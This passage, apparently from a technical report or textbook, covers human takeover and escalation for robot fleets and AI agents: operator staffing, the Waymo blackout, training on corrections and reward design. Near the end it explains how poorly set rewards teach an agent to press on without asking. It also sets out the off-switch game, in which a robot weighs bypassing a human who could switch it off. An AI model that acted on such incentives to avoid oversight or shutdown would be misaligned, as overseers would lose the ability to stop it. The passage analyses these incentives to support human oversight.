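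The comparison probably makes AutoIntervene look better than it is. It used versions of the other two monitors reimplemented for a type of policy they were not designed for, although it kept their original switching rules and methods for setting thresholds. It also covered only one disturbance on one task, and ten runs without a false alarm cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of one in four. More important for a designer, the operator put the box back before control returned to the robot, so the test does not show whether AutoIntervene can return control correctly when the scene stays changed, as it usually would after an operator has shut a valve or moved rubble. In a building unlike anything in its memory, AutoIntervene would probably leave the operator in control, which is safe but saves the operator no work.

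AutoIntervene also helped train better policies. On seven two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box, the researchers added the operators' corrections to the training data in two rounds. They then ran each policy 25 times per task without help.

| | Mean success | Extra time under operator control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 30.9% | – |
| AutoIntervene, after two rounds | 80.0% | 123 s |
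| Manual switching, after two rounds | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Ten extra full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |

AutoIntervene beat manual switching on five tasks and was slightly behind on two. Tang and Zhi attribute the overall difference to when control was returned to the robot. People tended to keep control after the robot had recovered, so their recordings included stretches that the policy could already handle. This explanation is plausible, but takeovers also started at different moments under the two methods, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The reported times exclude the time people spent watching the robot.

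In these experiments, the leader arms stayed aligned with the robot, so the operator could start correcting as soon as they received control. A remote operator overseeing three robots could not start immediately, so two rejections should stop the arm and send a help request. The test for returning control to the robot can stay much the same.

### A checklist for return

The operator should take over if either the robot or the operator detects a problem, but control should return to the robot only when its checks pass and the operator agrees. Returning control too early can break the valve, while waiting too long usually wastes some time. The valve robot could go through four checks before it gets control back.

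1. *The robot's reading of the scene.* The robot reports what it takes to be true, for example "valve closed, gripper empty, arm clear of the wheel". The operator compares this with the cameras. If the robot reports that the valve is open, the operator keeps control, because the policy would try to shut it again. A score like AutoIntervene's can support this check, but a match between pictures will not reveal a crack on the far side of the wheel.

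2. *The next planned action.* The program deletes old plans, tells the policy which step comes next and has it plan from fresh camera images. The screen shows the first second or two of the planned movement before the arm makes it. In *Body and Soul* (2026), where a vision-language model takes over instead of a human, the program repeats the instruction for the current stage at this point and keeps hold of any object in the gripper.

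3. *The operator's confirmation.* The operator presses a button to return control. Letting go of the controls is not enough, and neither is silence. If the link or a sensor fails before the button press arrives, the robot goes to its fallback state.

4. *A period of watching.* The robot starts slowly, and the operator keeps it on the main screen until it has completed a recognisable step, such as letting go of the wheel and backing a metre away. *Body and Soul* includes an automatic version of this, checking for progress after a short run of new policy actions. During this period, a single alarm should be enough to stop the arm. If the policy fails again for the same reason, the operator should finish that step by hand, since whatever defeated the policy is probably still there.

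## Deciding how many operators a fleet needs

While the operator watches the valve robot complete its first step after control returns to it, the other two robots must wait for any help they need. Whoever plans staffing for the control room therefore has to work out how many robots one operator can serve and what happens when several need help at once.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a common formula:

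fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

The valve robot's operator opened the request at 20 seconds and handed control back at 105, so the interaction time was 85 seconds. If a robot like this works alone for ten minutes between requests, its fan-out is (600 + 85) / 85, or about 8. If the operator also watches it for 35 seconds after each return, the fan-out drops to about 6.

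Experiments give a wide range of figures for fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for those that could not. Researchers led by Coventry University concluded that one person can safely monitor up to five autonomous road vehicles, according to Moran's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (2025). Some companies propose more than 30 vehicles per operator, which the review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* considers optimistic.

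Giving operators different roles can also help. Zhai and colleagues have two people supervise twelve robots. One only teleoperates, while the other walks among the robots, resets their tasks and identifies which robots need a takeover. Nobody could walk among the robots in a contaminated building, so a remote team would have to do the second job through cameras.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

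A fan-out of 8 does not mean that one operator should have eight valve robots. The formula works only if the robots ask in turn, each just as the operator finishes with the one before. Real requests bunch together. If the time between requests and the time each takes both vary randomly (following exponential distributions) around the averages above, the results are:

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for the operator |
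|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 23 s |
| 5 | 57% | 58 s |
| 8 | 82% | 147 s |
| 12 | 97% | 365 s |

With eight robots, the operator is idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet the average wait is nearly two and a half minutes. In the earlier example, asking the operator was worthwhile only if the wait was under 100 seconds, which limits the operator to six robots.

In a large fleet, a few waiting robots hardly reduce the number of new requests. For a single operator, the average wait is then

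wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time per request and ρ is the share of time that the operator is busy. As ρ approaches 1, the operator has less and less idle time in which to clear a backlog, so each chance cluster of requests delays more of those that follow. Operators who share one queue do much better, because a request waits only if all of them are busy. With 30-second requests, the approximate waits are:

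| Share of time busy | One operator | 70 operators sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | almost none |
| 80% | 2 min | 0.1 s |
| 90% | 4.5 min | 1 s |
| 95% | 9.5 min | 5 s |
| 99% | 50 min | 40 s |

A large team of operators can therefore work close to its limit while robots hardly wait for help, but such short waits give little warning that the limit is near. The calculation also assumes that robots ask for help independently, which they don't if the same event stops hundreds of them.

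Waymo's taxi service is large enough to illustrate both points. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. This ratio can't be compared with Coventry's limit of five, because Waymo's agents respond to requests for help and do not monitor the cars. Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, so the request rates and the 30-second handling time below are assumptions.

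At 30 seconds a request, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If each of 3,000 vehicles requests help once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and about 25 agents are busy. If 800 vehicles in one city start requesting help every three minutes while the other 2,200 still do so hourly, about 303 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by about 163 a minute.

The queue cannot grow at that rate for long, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. The average wait would level off at about four minutes, with roughly 480 of the 800 cars stopped. If the agents handled requests in order of arrival, cars in every other city would also wait four minutes. The 70 agents could keep up only if each of the 800 cars requested help at most about once every eight minutes.

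### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for the answer.

The timeline below combines two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also covers the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

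| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo blocks its route and it arrives 40 minutes late |
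| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a burning building, and a Waymo blocks one of them |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymos drove in the area, and some stopped more than once, so Walford and others were wrong to report nearly 1,600 stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars waited for an agent at a dark signal.

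How long those cars waited is still unknown. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as confidential. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. The only waiting times on public record are for the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one call lasted 53 minutes. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls in total, most of it on hold.

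The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of the 42, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were higher, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

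Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the backlog of confirmation requests to the scale of the outage. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers added at the hearing that PG&E had been too optimistic about restoring power, and that Waymo had let passengers finish their trips instead of cancelling them.

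Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that the company also sorted and assigned requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He points out that some Waymos were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first.

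The two sides largely agree that there were more requests than the available people could answer. They disagree about whether Waymo should have been ready, and the timeline supports the critics. Signals had been dark for five hours before the surge, and Waymo then took almost an hour to suspend service. Waymo's filing describes no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters were already moving a car at 2:20 pm. There is less evidence for Smith's suspicion about how Waymo sorted requests. Waymo has since introduced a kind of triage, but that doesn't show how it handled the queue that evening.

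Waymo also made changes to address the cause of the surge. A sudden rise in questions from cars about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), cars notified of the blackout no longer need to ask at dark signals. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and promised the city a line that stays open during large events.

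### Which request to answer first

Even a well-staffed team sometimes has more requests than free operators. Answering in order of arrival is simple and ensures that everyone gets an answer eventually, but it can leave a robot in danger behind one with a trivial question. The operator could instead start with the robot that faces the largest expected loss, or with the one where help would prevent the most loss per minute of work. In this invented example, the three rules give different answers:

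| Request, in order of arrival | Chance of failure without help | With help | Cost of failure | Operator's time | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this doorway clear? | 5% | 1% | 100 | 0.5 min | 8 |
| Robot trapped by rising water | 60% | 55% | 1,000 | 5 min | 10 |
| Gripper slipping on a valve | 15% | 1% | 500 | 1.4 min | 49 |

Order of arrival puts the doorway first. Ranking by risk puts the trapped robot first, with an expected loss of 600, although the operator can do little for it. Ranking by benefit puts the valve first, which is the best choice if the valve cannot wait five minutes. If the valve can wait safely but the trapped robot cannot because of the water, the operator should help the robot first. The ranking therefore also needs to include how quickly each chance to help will disappear. A minor request might never reach the front of the queue, so its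 priority should rise as it waits.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a simpler rule for software agents that share one person's attention. If every answer takes the same time, only the human can supply it, and the agents have no other work, the human should answer the most important requests first. The paper's agents can also find an answer themselves after asking, which makes the request unnecessary. A robot should likewise withdraw a request it no longer needs, as some of Waymo's cars do when they resolve a question while waiting.

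Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied ranking in fleets that also learn from the help they receive. A number of robots, N, share a policy and a much smaller number of humans, M. At each step, a program gives every robot a priority score and sends any free human to the highest-scoring robot that has no help. The human stays for a minimum time, so that they don't keep switching between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. The researchers judge the ranking by its return on human effort:

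return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

If two rankings lead to the same number of completed tasks but one uses half the human time, its return is about twice as high.

Hoque and colleagues rank robots for human help by putting stuck robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, the ranking leaves out stuck robots, because humans can improve a poor policy faster by demonstrating the task than by resetting robots that will soon fail again. The researchers tested the ranking with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Robots completed more tasks with this ranking than with the alternatives, which included random assignment and rankings based on earlier single-robot methods, and the return on human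 effort was up to 8.8 times as high.

The advantage was small when two people helped four real arms push blocks. People often choose arbitrarily between equally good movements, so a policy that learns from them can be uncertain even when it needs no help. The simulated supervisors were trained programs that understood each scene instantly and moved between robots without delay, so the 8.8 is weak evidence about a human control room. The order of priorities suits a warehouse better than a damaged reactor. In a reactor, a robot that is stuck but safe can usually wait, so a designer should prioritize robots at risk of causing damage.

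### When many robots ask at once

Better ranking of requests changes which robots wait, but operators who can answer 140 requests a minute still cannot keep up with 303. The designer then needs more operators, fewer questions from the robots, safer ways for robots to wait, or fewer robots at work.

Reserve staff are the most direct remedy. The hypothetical surge would need at least 152 agents, more than twice the 70 on duty, while an ordinary hour keeps 25 busy. Reserves need wages and regular practice even though they are seldom called on. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Spare staff may also help somewhat on normal days, since simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest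 that operators may work more effectively below full capacity. On-call staff cost less, but the backlog in the example forms within minutes, so they would have to start almost immediately.

Applying one answer to many robots takes the least labour. If an agent sends all 800 cars a single message that the signals are out, most of their 267 requests a minute disappear. But the cars' errors are then no longer independent. Suppose agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. If each car gets its own answer, about 16 of the 800 act on a wrong one, but if they all share one answer, there is a 2% chance that all 800 do. A second person should therefore check a shared answer, and it should expire after a set time. It should also cover only facts that the robots have in common, such as "the power is out in this district", and not facts that vary between them, such as "the crossing is clear".

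Safe waiting places, such as a kerb or a spot behind a shielding wall, make each minute of delay less harmful. To provide them, the designer has to add detours and reserve space, and may have to rule out routes that have no refuge nearby. Robots also use power while they wait, so they need enough charge to finish the job or drive out after a long delay, which shortens their useful working time.

Withdrawing part of the fleet early reduces requests before the queue becomes unmanageable. In the example, 70 agents could handle about 310 cars if each asked for help every three minutes, so about 490 of the 800 would have to leave. The company loses fares, and people lose transport during an emergency, sometimes because of a false alarm. The company can limit these losses by first refusing new trips, then withdrawing cars only if requests keep rising. The trigger should be well below the agents'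 full capacity, because departing cars still have to cross intersections with dark signals and may ask for help on the way.

Early withdrawal also matters because robots may be unable to leave later. Before the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymo had placed an employee in the city's emergency centre, agreed to restrict where people could hail its cars and prepared a team to move stuck vehicles by hand. Yet reports of stalled Waymos began more than two hours before the show, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Several cars ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach them.

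## Training robot policies on operator takeovers

Extra staff and early withdrawal help a control room cope with robots' requests for assistance, but training can reduce the problems that cause those requests. When the valve robot's operator moves the gripper to a spoke, a program can record the camera images and the operator's actions. Retraining the policy on these recordings, known as intervention data, may let the robot handle the next wet wheel without an operator.

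### From copying to correcting

A policy trained only on demonstrations copies people who rarely go off course. A small mistake takes it into a situation the demonstrations hardly cover, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too. This is called compounding error. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. On average, it will spend about 37 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 114 in a 200-step task. If it corrected every mistake at the next step, the averages would be one and two.

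More demonstrations of the same kind do little to fix this. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a recovery from a mistake in only 3.7% of episodes sampled from DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It collects the expert's actions in the states that the learner itself reaches:

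1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run it and record the states it gets into. The expert may control a share of the early runs, which shrinks in later rounds.
3. Have the expert label each state with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The third step is awkward with a real robot. When an expert turns the steering wheel while the policy drives, the car doesn't respond or seems to lag. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this makes the labels worse and can be unsafe. In their version, the human decides when to take over, has full control until the problem is over, and provides training data only during that time. It outperformed both DAgger and plain copying in simulated and real driving.

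HG-DAgger trains a robot's policy on the operator's actions during ordinary takeovers, but this works only if someone notices that a takeover is needed. An operator busy with another robot provides no training data, however badly the policy is performing.

### The seconds before a takeover

The recording of a takeover usually includes the mistake that led to it. A policy that copies the whole recording learns to make the mistake, such as letting the gripper slip, and then correct it. The simplest solution is to leave out the robot's part of the recording. Hu and colleagues discard all the robot's own steps from any run with a takeover, but keep whole runs that succeeded without one.

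Discarding those steps also discards the information that the operator objected to something. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to earn a reward, can use that information, but rescued runs can distort what it learns. Suppose the policy succeeds on its own only 10% of the time after a bad grip, but an operator rescues every such run. A program trained only on outcomes will estimate that a bad grip almost always leads to success.

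*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover below a reference action learned from successful human work. The robot takes ten steps a second, so these steps cover at most the last second before the takeover.

That suits an operator who is watching closely, but it would fail with the valve robot, which stopped 40 seconds before its operator took control. In the last second before the takeover, the robot was correctly holding still and waiting for help, so penalising that second would teach it not to wait. For remote operators, the training program should penalise the steps between the slip and the stop, and ignore the wait.

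In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) score the robot's actions instead. A second model estimates how far the robot is from success, and each action gets the label "positive" or "negative" depending on how much closer it seems to bring the robot. The policy trains on both positive and negative actions and receives the label "positive" during deployment. Human corrections always count as positive, which is reasonable only if operators always correct well. Amin and colleagues warn that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, and that taking over disrupts the task.

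### How much weight a correction gets

Corrections are usually a small share of the data a robot records. HIL-SERL, the reinforcement-learning system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore keeps two stores of data. The first holds demonstrations and corrections, and the second holds everything from the training runs, including the corrections. Half of each training batch comes from each store. If the first has 5,000 steps and the second 50,000, training uses each correction step 11 times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

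Too much weight on corrections can make a policy forget what it already does well. Zhai and colleagues, whose HELP system has two people supervising twelve robots, mix the original demonstrations, the corrections and the robots' own work in roughly equal parts. For continuous training, they also describe a rule that multiplies each example's loss L, a measure of how badly the policy predicts it, by

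exp(−L / τ)

where τ sets how cautious the rule is. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with a loss of 3 keeps only 5%. Unfamiliar recoveries therefore change the policy slowly at first. A designer who uses this rule should test whether the policy has actually learned the correction for a dangerous mistake, because that correction may be the least familiar example of all.

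### Teaching recovery as well as progress

An operator who takes over can continue the task from the robot's current position or first move the robot back to a position covered by the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues ask operators to return the robot to such a position and then complete the current stage of the task. To guide the operator, the screen marks the areas where the grippers spent the most time in the original demonstrations. The run ends after that stage, because any later stage would start from a situation that the human had helped to create.

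Going back is useful because it is often easier to learn than the difficult step, and it gives the policy another try. Suppose a step succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can go back after 90% of failures. With up to three tries, the step succeeds 89% of the time. In a task with five such steps, the chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 57%.

On a real two-armed robot, the resulting policy put a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75% on a similar task. The two used different robots and policies, so comparing their training hours gives only a rough guide. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that their method needed at most half as much data as collecting more full demonstrations.

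Both rules seem to matter. In simulation, operators without the first rule recorded three to ten times as much progress as recovery, while those with it recorded roughly equal amounts. Ending the run after the takeover also produced better policies than letting it continue.

A robot in a damaged building cannot abandon the job just because a recording has ended. The operator can hand back control and let the policy finish, and the training program can leave out whatever follows the takeover. The operator must also judge whether moving the robot back is safe, since doing so cannot undo a spill.

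### HELP: cutting up the robots' own work

With twelve robots running, most of the recordings involve no human. Zhai and colleagues use a vision-language model, VLAC-CUT, to divide these runs into four kinds of segment: progress, recovery, idling and movements that lead to failure. They train the policy only on progress and recovery. If the other segments were left in, a policy that had learned to recover would also learn from its own idling and errors, and might keep making mistakes and then correcting them.

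The person on the floor, who has watched many runs, also makes the takeovers more useful by resetting the scene to situations where the policy often fails. When this person presses a key to request a takeover of a robot, or a prediction model triggers the request, the system sends that robot's camera views to the teleoperator's headset.

The researchers tested HELP on four laboratory jobs and compared it with training on the corrections alone. In each round, both methods started from the same policy and used the same number of corrections.

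| Success rate | Original policy | Round 1: corrections only | Round 1: HELP | Round 2: corrections only | Round 2: HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Loading a microplate reader | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Moving four test tubes | 35% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Setting up a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% | – | – |

The second round of "corrections only" started from HELP's first-round policy, so that column does not show what corrections alone could achieve over two rounds. HELP also trained on 100 to 334 extra segments per round. No condition added the same runs uncut, so the experiment shows that the extra data helped but not how much of the benefit came from the cuts.

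VLAC-CUT makes many mistakes, so some harmful movements probably still get into the training data. When it ranked moments in unseen recordings by how likely the task was to be going backwards, its average precision was 39%, where 100% would mean that it ranked every real setback above all other moments. The next best model scored 22%.

### Reinforcement learning with takeovers

A policy that copies an operator's corrections is unlikely to outperform the operator. Reinforcement learning can produce one that does, because the robot also learns from what works when it tries something different.

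HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises success from camera images. The robot then practises while a person takes over when necessary, often at first and less often later. On most tasks, such as inserting a memory card, training took one to two and a half hours. The final policies succeeded in every test run. Policies that copied human actions, mostly trained by HG-DAgger with a similar number of takeovers, succeeded in 49.7% of runs on average. When the researchers removed the takeovers but provided 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on fitting a car dashboard panel.

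Luo and colleagues got very different results when they ran both methods on their own robot:

| Success without help, 60 runs | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block into place | 87% | 17% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 77% | 2% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

Here HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on every task. Practice time may explain much of the reversal. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, and HIL-SERL may have needed longer, since its original training took one to six hours. The percentages also come from repeated tests of finished policies, not from repeated training, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Neither paper's ranking is a safe basis for choosing a method for another site.

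Robots can sometimes learn a task without takeovers. Amin and colleagues trained a policy to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, using two rounds of 600 practice runs and no human corrections, and it succeeded 97% of the time. For assembling boxes, a longer job, they used 600 unaided runs and 360 with takeovers in each round, and output per hour doubled after two rounds. Unaided practice works when the robot can fail hundreds of times without serious consequences, so a robot learning to turn a valve in a contaminated building would have to practise on a mock-up.

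### How takeovers distort the record

Operators who step in early can make a policy look much better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish without help, and the operator takes over in the other 40 and completes 38. The log shows 98% success, but the policy's own rate could be 60% if every takeover was necessary, or far higher if most were not. The HIL-SERL paper reports this problem in its HG-DAgger runs, where frequent rescues probably made the success curve too high. Measuring the policy's own rate requires running it unaided where failure is harmless.

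Policies also learn operators' habits. Zhai and colleagues' teleoperators can take weeks or months to learn to insert a test tube well, which requires slowing down near the hole and lifting the tube high enough to clear it. If one operator lifts the tube high and another slides it in low, a policy that copies both may switch methods halfway. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that even one person may respond differently to the same scene, because people act partly from memory. Operators should therefore agree on a technique, and the recordings should identify who made each correction. Operators should also avoid keeping control too long, which Tang and Zhi blamed for the smaller training gains from manual switching.

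When HELP briefly loses the teleoperator's commands over the remote link, the robot's current policy fills the gap by predicting what the operator intended. A designer who copies this feature should mark the resulting movements in the recording. Otherwise, the next policy may learn from them as if a human had made them.

After retraining, the monitor needs new thresholds because the old ones were set for the previous policy. HELP's first round raised the average time for a successful test-tube run from 93 to 105 seconds, and successful RaC runs in simulation were also longer because they included retries. A monitor with the old time limit could flag these successful runs as failures. Even if the monitor stays equally accurate, a smaller share of its alarms will be real, because the new policy fails less often. The designer should collect successful runs of the new policy for calibration before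 putting it into service.

### Learning the task and learning when to ask

A policy can get better at closing valves without getting better at recognising a valve it cannot close, and most of these systems train only its ability to close them. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, is an exception because it updates its estimates of novelty and risk along with the policy.

| System | What it learns about the task | What it learns about needing help |
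|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The expert's actions in states the policy reaches | Nothing |
| HG-DAgger | The human's actions during takeovers | A threshold for the policy's uncertainty |
| ThriftyDAgger | The human's actions during takeovers | Estimates of novelty and risk |
| RaC | Progress and recovery | Nothing |
| HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL | Actions that lead to success | Nothing they use to ask for help |
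| π*0.6 | Actions that improve the chance or speed of success | Nothing, though its scoring model might serve as a monitor |
| HELP | Progress and recovery | A separate model that predicts takeovers |

HELP's takeover predictor learns from moments when the person on the floor pressed the key, contrasted with scenes from normal running. It learns when that person would step in, which is not quite the same as when the robot would fail. If the person is slow to notice a slipping gripper, the predictor will tend to be slow too, and any failure they miss may be among the examples of normal running. Zhai and colleagues do not report the predictor's accuracy.

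These labels also go out of date. A wet wheel that required a takeover last month may be easy for the retrained policy, but the old recording still trains the predictor to call for help. A designer should test the new policy on such scenes in a mock-up and remove the label if the policy succeeds reliably. None of these systems rewards the policy for asking for help at the right time, as some training methods for AI agents do.

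## Training AI agents to stop and ask

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can use tools to run code, query a database or send a message. An agent can also plan for a robot, choosing steps such as "go to the pump room" and "close valve 12" while a separate policy controls the robot's movements. An agent escalates when it stops and passes a decision to a human. Developers of software agents now train and test escalation directly, but developers of robot policies have rarely done so.

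*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which the agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it would spend more than its limit. On long jobs, it can pause, notify someone by email or chat, and resume once that person approves.

### What an escalation should contain

The person who receives an escalation may not have seen any of the work that led to it. For example, an agent planning a robot's actions might have to close valve 12, but the drawing shows the valve on the left pipe and the tag is on the right one.

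| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | "Stopped before closing valve 12. The drawing and the tag disagree about which valve it is." |
| Evidence | Photographs of both valves, the drawing, and the pressure in each pipe |
| Options | Close the left valve, close the right valve, leave both open, or "cannot tell" |
| What is irreversible | "Closing the wrong valve cuts off a pump's cooling. The pump may seize within two minutes, and reopening the valve will not repair it." |
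| If nobody replies | "The robot will touch neither valve. After ten minutes it will drive back to the entrance." |

An agent's reason for stopping should name one specific gap, because "please advise" leaves the operator to find the problem. The agent should also state the consequence of each option it offers, which a Waymo vehicle's question about a school bus in Austin did not do.

If the operator doesn't reply, the agent should take the safest action available, even if it rates another option as more likely to be right. Otherwise, a lost connection has the same effect as an approval. The five-minute limit in Electric Elves caused two errors in a similar way.

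### How rewards teach an agent to press on

A well-written message is useless if the agent never sends it. In reinforcement learning, whether it does depends on how the designer scores success, failure and asking. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −L, and asking a human, who then succeeds, earns 1 minus a charge c. If f is the agent's chance of failing alone, the average rewards are

acting alone: (1 − f) − f × L = 1 − f × (1 + L)

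asking: 1 − c

Asking earns more when

f > c / (1 + L)

This is the expected-cost rule again, with a failure counted as 1 + L, the lost reward plus the penalty. With c = 0.2 and L = 9, the agent should ask when its chance of failure is above 2%. If the designer leaves out the penalty, L is 0 and the threshold rises to 20%. An agent with a 10% chance of wrecking a pump then earns more reward on average by continuing without asking.

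A very small c causes the opposite problem. With c = 0.01 and L = 9, the agent asks whenever its chance of failure is above 0.1%. The table shows the results of each reward on 100 risky jobs (a 10% chance of failure each) and 100 routine ones (1%). The last column gives the score for each result under the true values, c = 0.2 and L = 9.

| Reward used in training | Risky jobs | Routine jobs | Requests | True value |
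|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2, L = 9 | Asks | Acts alone | 100 | 170 |
| c = 0.2, L = 0 | Acts alone | Acts alone | 0 | 90 |
| c = 0.01, L = 9 | Asks | Asks | 200 | 160 |

In this example, an agent loses far more by continuing without asking than by asking too often. But the table keeps the true penalty for a request fixed at 0.2, and in a busy control room, doubling the number of requests would raise that penalty.

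Many tests of agents favour guessing even more strongly. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that ordinary benchmarks supply complete instructions and reward only correct results, so a lucky guess scores as well as a careful question. If an agent gets no points for stopping and loses none for a wrong answer, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises its expected score.

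If the human also fails with probability h, with the same penalty, the threshold for asking becomes h + c / (1 + L), so a 1% error rate raises it from 2% to 3%. An agent that learns by trial and error never calculates this threshold. When its chance of failure is 3% and the human never fails, pressing on earns 1 instead of the 0.8 for asking about 97 times in 100. Unless training includes enough repetitions for the occasional −9 to outweigh those small gains, the agent will learn to press on even though the reward is correct.

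### The off-switch game

An agent that asks for help might still have reason to prevent a human from stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a simple model in which a robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's objective is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for them.

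Suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human can tell which case it is, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is worth 4 more because the human knows which case it is and the robot doesn't.

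Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and can turn into a loss if the human makes mistakes. The next table extends the example to a human who chooses wrongly 5% or 40% of the time, and to robots that are more confident that the action is good.

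| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Deferring, no human errors | Deferring, 5% errors | Deferring, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |

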